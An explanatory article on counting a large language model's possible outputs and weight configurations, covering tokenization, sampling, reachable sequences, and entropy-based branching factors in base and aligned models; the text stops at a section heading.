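# How many outputs and weight configurations a large language model has, and what the numbers imply

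## Tokens, weights and sampling: what is being counted

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every piece that could come next. The software running it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The list of pieces is finite, the text has a maximum length, and everything the model has learned is stored in a finite set of numbers. So a model has a definite number of possible outputs, and a definite number of different models would fit in the same storage. For current models, the first number has millions of digits and the second has billions or trillions of digits.

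School arithmetic is enough to calculate how many outputs and weight configurations a model has. Keeping track of what is being counted is harder, because people use "state space" for at least four different things.

### Tokens, vocabulary and context window

Tokens are pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words. The tokenizer, a program separate from the model, splits text into tokens. The vocabulary is the complete list of possible tokens, and V is its size.

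The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly turns the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text into a new token. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives an example with three letters. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab, so ab becomes a new token d and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, which becomes e and leaves ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, and the vocabulary has grown from three tokens to five.

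Production vocabularies come from far more text. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the common range at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. Meta's open model family Llama 3 has 128,256, which *TokEval* (2026) confirms against the trained model. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 151,643 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. It also lists 128,000 for Llama 3.1, because some counts leave out the 256 places reserved for special markers, such as the one that ends a message.

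As a rule of thumb, a token of English averages about four characters, or 3.5 for Anthropic's Claude models according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Other languages need more tokens for the same content. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran translations of the same sentences through the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that Amharic needed 7.4 times as many tokens as English. A count of token sequences is therefore not a count of messages, and a fixed token limit holds much less Amharic than English.

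That limit is the context window, K, which is the largest number of tokens, prompt and output together, that the model can take into account. In Microsoft's example, a nine-token prompt in a 100-token window leaves 91 tokens for the answer. Tokens the model generates in hidden reasoning, or "thinking", also count towards the window, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. A provider may cap the output separately. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000.

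### Weights, logits and the softmax

A language model gets from the prompt to the next token by a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that combines numbers from the text with the model's weights. Weights, or parameters, are stored numbers set during training. A model has N weights, and a weight configuration is one assignment of values to all N. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

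The calculation ends in V raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and t is a number called the temperature, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / t) / [exp(z₁ / t) + exp(z₂ / t) + … + exp(z_V / t)]

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. A toy model makes the rest easier to see. Its vocabulary is *sun*, *rain* and *snow*, its window is three tokens, and it continues a one-token prompt with two more tokens, like a crude weather forecast. Real models compute their logits from everything in the window. This one looks only at the latest token and reads the logits off a table, so its nine weights are simply the entries of that table:

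| Latest token | Logit for *sun* | Logit for *rain* | Logit for *snow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sun* | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0 |
| *rain* | 0 | 2.89 | 0 |
| *snow* | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 |

Suppose the prompt is *snow*. The exponentials of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 are very nearly 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so at temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Doing the same for the second step gives the whole tree of outputs:

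```
snow ─┬─ 0.6 ─ sun  ─┬─ 0.40 ─ sun     0.240
      │              ├─ 0.35 ─ rain    0.210
      │              └─ 0.25 ─ snow    0.150
      ├─ 0.3 ─ rain ─┬─ 0.05 ─ sun     0.015
      │              ├─ 0.90 ─ rain    0.270
      │              └─ 0.05 ─ snow    0.015
      └─ 0.1 ─ snow ─┬─ 0.60 ─ sun     0.060
                     ├─ 0.30 ─ rain    0.030
                     └─ 0.10 ─ snow    0.010
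```

Each path from left to right is one output, and the number at its end is the product of the probabilities on its branches. In a full-sized model, too, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the last token.

### Picking the next token

Greedy decoding scores only the V possible next tokens at each step and always takes the one with the highest logit. Starting from *snow*, it picks *sun* twice, an output with probability 0.24. The most probable output is *rain rain*, at 0.27, but greedy decoding misses it because *rain* is less likely than *sun* as the first token. As Baptista and colleagues point out, the only sure way to find the most probable output is to score every path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with length.

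Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so *sun* follows *snow* six times in ten. The temperature, t, changes the probabilities. At t = 0.5 the first-step probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at t = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As t approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, which is why "temperature zero" is another name for greedy decoding.

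At any temperature above zero, however, each of the V tokens has a nonzero probability at every step in exact arithmetic, because an exponential is never zero. All nine outputs in the tree therefore remain possible.

Top-p sampling does remove branches. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote incoherent text when they sampled from all its probabilities and fell into repetitive loops when they searched for the most probable text. They attributed the incoherence to a tail of tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely but with a significant combined probability. If such a tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one token from it.

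Their remedy is to keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drop the rest, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.8, the toy model keeps *sun* and *rain* at the first step. After *sun* it keeps all three tokens, because the top two add up to only 0.75. After *rain* it keeps only *rain*, so four of the nine possible outputs remain in total.

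Users do not always control these settings. According to Anthropic, a request that sets temperature or top-p on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error.

### Four things people call the state space

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses "state" for any token sequence that fits in the context window, whether a user or the model wrote it. Its smallest example has a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. This definition suits the paper's purpose of treating a model as a system that moves from one sequence to the next. Elsewhere, "state" may refer to the prompt alone, an output that can follow a given prompt, the numbers inside the model while it runs, or the values of the weights.

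| What varies | Number in the toy model | In a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3 | Changes with every request |
| Output for one prompt | 9 | Can change between runs under sampling |
| Activations | 3 rows of logits | Change with every token |
| Weight configuration | 2¹⁴⁴, at 16 bits per weight | Stays the same until the provider changes the model |

The prompt in a commercial system includes the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, tool descriptions and instructions from the provider or developer. Two people who type the same question may therefore be sending different prompts.

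Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they are easy to overcount. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, from 768 to more than 16,000 of them in the range that Avesani and colleagues give. Even 768 numbers of 16 bits each have 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible patterns. But the activations cannot vary freely, because the weights and the text so far determine them, apart from small rounding differences between runs. The toy model, for example, can only look up three rows of logits, even though the same storage could hold other rows.

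Unlike the other three, the weights do not change when the model is used. A conversation changes the text in the window, while further training changes the weights and produces a new configuration. The number of weight configurations therefore describes the models that could have existed in the same storage, and nothing a user types will move a deployed model from one configuration to another.

### Bits, digits and logarithms

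The entry 2¹⁴⁴ in the table is the number of possible configurations of nine 16-bit weights, which take up 144 bits in total. One such weight has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns, and each additional weight multiplies the total by 65,536. These totals soon become too long to write out, so people quote the exponent or the number of digits instead.

Each bit contributes about 0.301 of a digit, because 10 to the power 0.301 is almost exactly 2. The toy model's weights take 144 bits, and 144 × 0.301 = 43.3, so the number of possible configurations is between 10⁴³ and 10⁴⁴ and has 44 digits. One digit is equivalent to about 3.32 bits.

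Recording a choice among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens takes just under 17 bits, or 5.1 decimal digits. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by 128,256. There are about 16.4 billion sequences of two tokens. The number of ten-token sequences has 52 digits, and the number of hundred-token sequences, each roughly a paragraph long, has 511. Greedy decoding generates a hundred tokens by scoring only about 12.8 million candidates, 128,256 at each step.

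The number of digits in a figure grows much more slowly than the figure itself, so differences that look important can barely change it. Leaving out Llama's 256 special markers changes the hundred-token count by a factor of only 1.2, less than a tenth of a digit. A number with 1,000 digits is roughly the square of one with 500, rather than twice as large.

### Possible, likely and different in effect

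Most confusion about these counts comes from failing to distinguish how many outputs or weight configurations are possible, how many are likely, and how many differ in effect.

Which outputs are possible depends on the decoding rule. With the same weights, the toy model can give nine different answers to *snow* under plain sampling, four under top-p at 0.8 and one under greedy decoding. A figure for "possible outputs" that does not name the rule is usually based on plain sampling, which gives the largest number.

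Counting only likely outputs reduces the number much further, and enormously so for long texts. In the toy model, five of the nine outputs carry 93% of the probability. Holtzman and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the vast majority of the probability at each step sat on between one and a thousand tokens. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) applies the same idea to whole contexts. Few words can sensibly follow "cat", for example, so if b is the typical number of sensible next tokens, the number of plausible contexts is closer to V × b^(K−1) than to V^K. This estimate is rough because b varies a great deal from one position to the next. Entropy, the average surprise of a random outcome, gives a more careful measure.

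Whether two outputs differ in effect depends on what the reader needs. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, the nine forecasts fall into two groups, those that mention rain (54% of the probability) and those that do not. Some different token sequences produce identical text. In the byte-pair example above, a followed by b spells the same text as the single token d.

Different weight configurations can also produce the same behavior. Adding 1 to all three logits in any row of the toy model's table multiplies every exponential in that row by the same factor, which the softmax divides out, so the probabilities stay the same. Raising only the logit for *sun* after *snow* from 1.79 to 1.80 shifts the probabilities slightly, but greedy decoding still gives the same answer to every prompt. The 44-digit count includes all of these configurations as separate models.

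## How many token sequences exist, and how many a model can produce

A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n sequences of n tokens, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by V. For Llama 3.1, each token adds 5.108 digits to that number, so there are about 10^2,554 possible replies of 500 tokens.

### From one length to the whole window

Counting everything that fits in a window means adding up the sequences of every length from 1 to K. If S = V + V^2 + … + V^K, then multiplying S by V raises every exponent by one. Subtracting S from VS cancels every term except V^(K+1) and V. Dividing what remains by V − 1 gives

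S = V(V^K − 1) / (V − 1)

For the toy model, with a vocabulary of three tokens and a window of three, S = 3 × 26 / 2 = 39, made up of 3 sequences of one token, 9 of two and 27 of three. With a realistic vocabulary, nearly all sequences fill the window. Only about one in 128,000 of Llama 3.1's sequences is shorter, so V^K closely approximates S.

| Model | Vocabulary (V) | Window (K) | Sequences that fill the window |
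|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 1,024 | 10^4,814 |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,256 | 131,072 | 10^669,526 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 129,280 | 1,048,576 | 10^5,359,829 |

The last row uses the vocabulary and window from the *DeepSeek-V4* configuration. Its exponent is about 1,100 times GPT-2's, almost entirely because the window is 1,024 times longer. The larger vocabulary adds only 9% to the digits per token. Other recent models have windows of similar length. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has a window of one million tokens, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

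The number of weights does not appear in the formula. Meta's OPT models range from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same 50,272 tokens for all of them. The smallest and largest models therefore have the same number of possible outputs at any length, although the largest has 1,400 times as many weights.

A limit on reply length reduces the number of sequences a model can produce. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but a maximum output of 128,000. If GPT-5.5 has the same 201,088-token vocabulary as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the number of possible sequences that fill its window has about 5.6 million digits, and the number of possible replies of maximum length has about 680,000 digits.

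Zekri and colleagues describe a model as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. The chain has S states, each of which is a possible text in the window. Generating a token adds it to the text and, once the window is full, removes the oldest token, so each state has exactly V possible next states. In their 14-state example, the table of transition probabilities has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, and 28 are nonzero. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, they estimate about 10^9,632 nonzero entries, against 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. The training text could include only a tiny fraction of the transitions, so almost all the probabilities the model can compute are for contexts that did not appear in training.

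In 1950, Claude Shannon estimated the number of possible chess games. He assumed about 1,000 possibilities for a move by White and the reply by Black, and 40 such pairs in a typical game, which gives 1,000^40 = 10^120 games. Llama 3.1 has more possible sequences than that at a length of 24 tokens, about one sentence. The comparison favors the model, because Shannon counted only legal moves, about 30 in each position, while V^n allows every token at every step and so counts almost entirely gibberish. The branching factor, the effective number of next-token choices per step, is a closer counterpart to Shannon's 30.

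### Different tokens, same text

V^n counts many texts more than once because different token sequences can spell the same text. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the vocabulary *a*, *ab*, *b*, *c*, *ca* and *cab*. The word "cab" has four tokenizations: *cab*, *ca* + *b*, *c* + *ab*, and *c* + *a* + *b*.

A program can count tokenizations without listing them by working from left to right. There is one way to spell "c" and there are two ways to spell "ca", as a single token or as *c* then *a*. The last token of "cab" can be *cab* (one way), *ab* after "c" (one way) or *b* after "ca" (two ways), which makes four ways in total. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a diagram based on the same idea to count tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary. The counts are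 52 for the word "Tokens" and more than 10^267 for the paper's own abstract.

A tokenizer always picks the same one of these, the canonical tokenization, and training text normally contains no others. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that the canonical share of all token sequences shrinks exponentially with length. Most of the sequences counted in the table above are therefore alternative tokenizations of texts that also have a canonical one.

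Counting only texts made of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard gives a crude lower bound on the number of distinct texts. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes a separate token for each of these characters, so the canonical tokenization of such a text never has more tokens than characters. Every string of 131,072 of these characters therefore fits in the window. There are 95^131,072 such strings, or about 10^259,224, so the number of distinct texts that fit in Llama 3.1's window has between 259,000 and 670,000 digits.

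Alternative tokenizations matter less for probability than for counting, at least in short texts. For "Tokens", Geh and colleagues found that the canonical tokenization held nearly all the probability and the other 51 shared the rest. But there are exceptions, such as the invented word "Hypnopaturist". Google's Gemma model gave 99.5% of the word's probability to *Hyp* + *no* + *patu* + *rist*, and only 0.04% to the canonical *Hyp* + *nop* + *atu* + *rist*.

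The probability of non-canonical tokenizations adds up in long texts. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the total probability of a text over all its tokenizations and compared it with that of the canonical one. The difference in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability, was usually below 0.5%. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, it was 0.005 bits per character. Over 1,000 characters, this adds up to 5 bits, so the canonical tokenization has about 1/32 of the text's total probability.

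Vieira and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they ruled out noncanonical sequences, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 fit real text better by 1.4 bits per text. By their formula, this means only about 38% of the texts the model generates without a prompt are canonical from start to finish. Geh and colleagues also found that the canonical share fell as generated texts grew longer, and that most of the noncanonical tokenization occurred in code and in languages other than English.

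Different tokenizations of the same prompt cannot simply be counted as one, because the model receives them as different inputs. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues split the text of 20 benchmarks into tokens at random and gave it to models trained to follow instructions. Qwen-2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo-2 7B 73.1%. The models still answered mostly in canonical tokens. The performance loss also varies between languages, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

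### What sampling leaves possible

In exact arithmetic, the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so plain sampling can produce any of the V^n sequences from any prompt, including every noncanonical one. In the Markov chain of Zekri and colleagues, the model can therefore get from any full window to any other in K steps. They prove that if the chain runs for long enough, the probability of being in each state no longer depends on the prompt.

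How long that takes depends heavily on temperature. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with the 14 states of their example. At temperature 2 it settled into its long-run probabilities after about 30 steps, and at temperature 1 after about 300. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps, even though every transition possible at temperature 2 was still possible.

Top-p sampling makes most sequences impossible, though at p = 1 it removes nothing. Holtzman and colleagues found that the vast majority of the probability at each step falls on at most about 1,000 tokens. If GPT-2 kept 1,000 tokens at every step, the number of texts that fill its window would drop from 10^4,814 to 1,000^1,024 = 10^3,072. That is fewer than one in 10^1,700 of the original sequences, but still far too many to list. Which sequences remain possible depends on the prompt.

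### What a short prompt can reach

Greedy decoding produces exactly one output for each prompt. A sequence is accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it this way.

There are V^m prompts of m tokens, so they can produce at most V^m different outputs, however long those outputs are. This follows from the pigeonhole principle, regardless of how the model works. Of the V^n sequences of length n, m-token prompts can reach a share of at most V^m / V^n = V^(m−n). This share falls by a factor of V for each token by which the output is longer than the prompt. In Llama 3.1, 20-token prompts can reach at most 10^102 of the 10^2,554 possible 500-token replies.

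The actual number may be much lower, because different prompts can lead to the same output. In the toy model, both *sun* and *snow* lead to *sun sun*, while *rain* leads to *rain rain*, so the model can produce only two of the nine outputs. Longer prompts would not add more, because this model's output depends only on the latest token.

When the prompt is at least as long as the output, the pigeonhole argument sets no limit. A prompt could contain the whole text and ask the model to repeat it. But the prompt and output share the context window, so an output that fills more than half of it must be longer than its prompt. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 therefore cannot produce most sequences of more than 65,536 tokens from any prompt.

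### Soft prompts and finite precision

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to inputs that cannot be typed. A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, converts each prompt token into a vector, a list of d numbers. Researchers can skip the tokens and feed in a sequence of their own vectors, called a "soft prompt". These vectors need not match any token, so V^m no longer limits the number of prompts.

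Rounding still does. Suppose every number in a vector lies between −r and r, and the model cannot tell apart two values closer than ε. Each number then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values. A soft prompt of m vectors contains dm numbers, so the model can distinguish at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

soft prompts. Under greedy decoding each gives one output, so this is also a ceiling on the number of accessible sequences. Setting it equal to V^n and taking logarithms gives the length beyond which some sequences must be out of reach:

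n = m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

The upper limit on output length is proportional to m. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, Meyer and colleagues give d = 1,536, V = 151,936 and r of about 154, and they set ε to 2^−10, or roughly 0.001. With these values, the formula allows about 1,630 output tokens for each vector in the prompt. For a typed prompt, the pigeonhole argument allows only one output token per prompt token. The limits differ because a token can hold about 17 bits, while a vector can hold about 28,000.

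This proof gives an upper bound that grows linearly, but it does not show that the actual limit also grows linearly, so Meyer and colleagues measured it. They used cramming, which Kuratov and colleagues had introduced in a 2025 paper on compressing 1,568 tokens into a single vector. Cramming freezes the model's weights and adjusts the numbers in the soft prompt over 3,000 rounds to make a chosen target text as probable as possible. The model then generates greedily from the finished prompt, and only an exact copy of the target counts as a success.

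They ran this on models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, the largest with 3 billion weights. For each combination of prompt length and target length, they tried 20 targets, using passages from old books in one set of tests and random tokens in another. For a given number of vectors, success stayed high up to a certain target length and then fell sharply.

In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the length at which half the targets succeeded grew almost linearly as the prompt went from one vector to five. R² was 0.999 for book passages and 0.995 for random tokens (1 is a perfect line). Each fit used only five points, but the other model families also showed roughly linear growth. The book passages could be longer than the random sequences, probably because the model already predicts much of ordinary prose, so the prompt has to supply less.

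The measured slopes were well below the bound. For book passages, the simplest version of the bound was 7.8 to 20.4 times too high, depending on the model. The gap was largest for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, which reached about 80 tokens per vector, compared with a bound of 1,630.

Part of the gap comes from treating all tokens as equally easy to reach. When Meyer and colleagues sampled points from the space that this model's final vectors occupy, a single token was the top choice at 81% of them. Correcting for such differences, and for the shape of the space, reduced the ratios to between 4.6 and 10.8. The paper's abstract describes the bound as tight to within a factor of less than 10. This is true of five of the seven models after these corrections and of three before them.

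Some of the remaining gap may be due to the search. A soft prompt that produces a text proves that the text is accessible, but the search can fail even when such a prompt exists. The true limit therefore lies somewhere between the measured line and the theoretical one. Some sequences are accessible at any length, because a model that falls into a loop can repeat itself for as long as it runs.

### How an inaccessible text can still appear

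Calling most sequences inaccessible can be confusing, because plain sampling can produce every sequence. Meyer and colleagues add to the confusion by writing in their introduction that "no choice of prompt, context length, or inference strategy" can produce an inaccessible sequence. This is true of greedy decoding but not of plain sampling.

The same paper later makes the more careful claim that if a sequence is inaccessible under greedy decoding, no random decoding method can generate it with a probability above 50%. This is because a sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it cannot exceed any of them. If the sequence had a probability above 50%, each token would also have a probability above 50% at its step, which would make it the most likely token. Greedy decoding would then pick every token in the sequence, so the sequence would be accessible.

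In the toy model, *sun rain* is inaccessible because no prompt makes it the greedy output. Sampling from *snow* still produces it 21% of the time.

The argument works for temperature, top-k (which keeps a fixed number of top tokens) and top-p, because none of them changes which token is most likely. It fails for beam search, which Meyer and colleagues also name. Beam search tracks several partial texts at once and returns the most probable one it finds, with no randomness. When beam search tracks two partial texts, the toy model always continues *snow* with *rain rain*, the output that greedy decoding misses.

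The pigeonhole argument also applies to sampling, where it gives a much stricter limit than the 50% cap. For one prompt, the probabilities of all outputs of a given length add up to 1, so at most a trillion of them can have a probability of one in a trillion or more. There are 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens, so at most 10^114 replies of 500 tokens can have a probability that high for at least one of them. The rest of the 10^2,554 possible replies have a positive probability, but it is below one in a trillion for every one of those prompts.

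### Prompts of any length

Meyer and colleagues also argue that the number of accessible sequences stays finite however long the prompt becomes. This is automatic with a finite window, because only finitely many prompts fit. They intend the result to hold with an unlimited window too, which requires a stronger assumption than rounding.

They treat the prompt as a cloud of points, one for each token's vector. The Wasserstein distance between two clouds is how far, on average, the points of one would have to move to form the other. They assume that a model cannot distinguish two clouds closer together than some fixed distance, so it can distinguish only finitely many clouds, no matter how many points they contain.

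Replacing one token in a million-token prompt moves the average by about a millionth of the distance between the old vector and the new one. Past some length, the assumption therefore implies that the model cannot detect any one-token change, even though a single "not" can reverse an instruction. Developers test whether models can find small details in long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* cites one such test, OpenAI's MRCR benchmark, in which the model must find several items.

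Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary rounding does not imply their assumption, and they offer a weaker one: deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of the tokens does not affect the model. They consider this "trivially true" for a fraction such as 0.001%. In a million-token prompt, 0.001% is ten tokens, which is enough to delete the user's question.

Something like their assumption may hold for astronomically long prompts. A transformer combines information from the prompt by attention, a weighted average in which each token's weight is the exponential of a score. If the scores are bounded, one token's share of the average eventually becomes so small, as the prompt grows, that it is lost to rounding. But this can take a very long prompt, because the weights are exponential and a token whose score is 30 higher than the others' outweighs ten trillion of them combined.

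Meyer and colleagues present a copying test as evidence for the limit. They trained models to repeat random strings of up to 50 tokens, stopping when a model copied 50-token strings perfectly or after 10,000 training steps. They then tested the models on longer strings. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and collapsed beyond a length that differed from model to model.

The theorem cannot explain the collapse. With the dimensions that Meyer and colleagues list, its threshold is above 10^2,900 tokens for each of their seven models, and the failures all occurred within ordinary context windows. A simpler explanation is that the models were trained to copy only strings of up to 50 tokens and learned a method that did not work on longer ones. Failing to copy a string also shows only that the prompt containing the string does not produce it, even though another prompt might.

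## How many outputs are likely: entropy and the branching factor

Plain sampling can produce any of the V^n sequences of n tokens, but nearly all of them have negligible probability. The entropy of the model's output distribution gives an estimate of how many are likely.

### From probabilities to an effective number

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p. It is zero for a certain outcome, 0.69 for heads on a coin toss and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. Entropy, H, is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

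H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The natural logarithm gives H in nats and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

If a model has M equally likely outputs, each has probability 1/M, so H = ln M and exp(H) = M. When the probabilities are unequal, exp(H) is called the effective number of outputs, meaning the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy. For the toy model's nine continuations of *snow*, H is 1.75 nats, so the effective number of outputs is 5.8.

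The branching factor spreads this number over the n steps of the output:

B = exp(H / n)

For the toy model, B is the square root of 5.8, or about 2.4. A tree with 2.4 branches at every step would have about 5.8 endpoints after two steps.

Entropy also adds up step by step. The toy model's first step has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Its second step has 1.08 after *sun*, 0.39 after *rain* and 0.90 after *snow*, which averages 0.86 when weighted by how often each word comes first. Before rounding, the two steps add up to 1.75 again. This matters for real models because a program can compute the entropy of one step from V probabilities but cannot list V^n outputs.

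A branching factor depends on the sampling settings, so it means little unless they are stated. Top-p sampling at 0.8 lowers the toy model's effective number from 5.8 to 3.9, and greedy decoding lowers it to 1.

### Estimating the branching factor from 50 outputs

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured branching factors mainly in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt, using temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 in their main experiments.

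For a short output, they computed the entropy at every step, after top-p had removed the unlikely tokens, and divided the total by the output's length. For a long output, they took −ln of the whole output's probability and divided it by the length, which takes less computation because it needs only the probability of each chosen token. They recommend switching methods somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens. They then averaged the results over the 50 outputs and exponentiated that average to get the branching factor for the prompt. The figure for the task is the average branching factor over its prompts.

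Log-probability can approximate entropy because the surprise of a sampled token equals, on average, the entropy of its step. The differences at individual steps largely cancel over many steps, but two steps are too few. In the toy model, *rain rain* has a surprise of 1.31 and its steps have a total entropy of 1.29, while *sun sun* has a surprise of 1.43 and its steps have a total entropy of 1.98.

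Shannon proved a result of this kind in 1948 for stationary sources, whose statistics are the same at every point in the text. Language models don't meet that condition, because each new token changes the probabilities of the next. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version without that condition, and Yang and colleagues give a shorter proof.

Let Z be the surprise of the token chosen at a step minus the entropy of that step. Given everything generated earlier, the average of Z is zero, whatever the earlier tokens were. The values of Z at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens themselves depend on one another. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances. If no single variance exceeds C, the average of n values has a variance of at most C/n, and a standard result called Chebyshev's inequality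 gives

P(|average of Z| ≥ ε) ≤ C / (n ε²)

The right-hand side goes to zero as n grows. The proof requires only that log-probabilities are bounded, which holds in practice because computers store numbers with finite precision.

Without stationarity, the conclusion is also weaker. The surprise per token approaches the average entropy *along that particular output*, and this average may differ between outputs for the same prompt. This is one reason to average over many outputs.

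Fifty samples may still be too few. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, their entropy estimates for one Llama model kept rising, because small samples miss rare outputs. They advise treating their absolute values as lower bounds and putting more trust in ratios between models. Branching factors also depend on the tokenizer, because longer tokens mean fewer steps. Raw values are therefore comparable only between models that share a vocabulary.

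### Training narrows the choice, and so does the text itself

Yang and colleagues compared base models with aligned models, which have had further training to follow instructions and preferences, on tasks that included multiple-choice questions, news articles, stories and a writing exercise with banned words. Base models typically had two to five times the branching factor of their aligned versions. The gap was widest in the first few positions, where it reached 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its aligned version. In the Llama models, alignment made more difference than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. Extra detail did not reliably lower the branching factor, and in the banned-words exercise, a longer list of banned words raised it.

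In most cases the branching factor also fell as the output grew longer. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, so the decline doesn't seem to occur only because a story or an argument becomes more predictable once it is under way. The researchers tested whether the model's own text was responsible by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of the output with random ones and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again, in both base and aligned models.

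Unexpected messages had a similar effect. In one scenario, a model planned a route for a warehouse robot and then received a message. The branching factor was higher if the message said that a cart was blocking the corridor, or consisted of random characters, than if it said that all was going to plan. The increase was smaller in heavily aligned models, and sometimes close to zero.

The effect of each training stage varies between models. Developers usually begin alignment with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In the story task, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 by 42.3%, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-weight version, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.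 In a third set of models, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO lowered it further to 2.17.

Yang and colleagues suspect that alignment mostly steers a model towards predictable continuations that the base model already had. To test this, they had the base Llama 3 70B write answers, with a smaller aligned model supplying one word wherever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answers, and the branching factor fell. A few words are enough to narrow the range of a base model's likely continuations, but this does not show that alignment training works in the same way.

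### Does a narrow choice make answers more stable?

If only a few tokens are likely, changing the sampling settings should make little difference. Yang and colleagues tested this on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at temperature 1, no top-p cut | Relative drop |
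|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, aligned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

At each size, the aligned models lost less than the base model. The paper summarizes this as a drop of under 10% for aligned models, but the aligned 8B model lost twice that, slightly more than the 70B base model. The branching factor cannot be the only influence, because in a related test of how much accuracy varied between runs, a 70B model and an 8B model had the same branching factor of 1.23 but standard deviations of 14 and 27 percentage points.

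In another experiment, the researchers took answers from the DeepSeek model in the last row of the table, kept the text up to the 25th or the 200th token, and sampled new endings. They report that performance dropped substantially at both positions, and conclude that the model is by then locked into one line of reasoning.

That explanation cannot be right for the average accuracy of single answers if the sampling settings stayed the same. When a model samples a beginning and then a new ending for it, the result has the same probabilities as an ordinary output, so it is correct just as often on average. Branching late can still make majority votes less accurate, because all the endings of one beginning share its mistakes and a vote among them corrects fewer errors. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, does describe the comparison in terms of majority votes, which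 were more accurate when the answers branched early than when they branched late. The result is a good reason to start separate attempts from the beginning, but weak evidence that late changes make an answer worse.

### From 1.28 choices per step to 10^54 outputs

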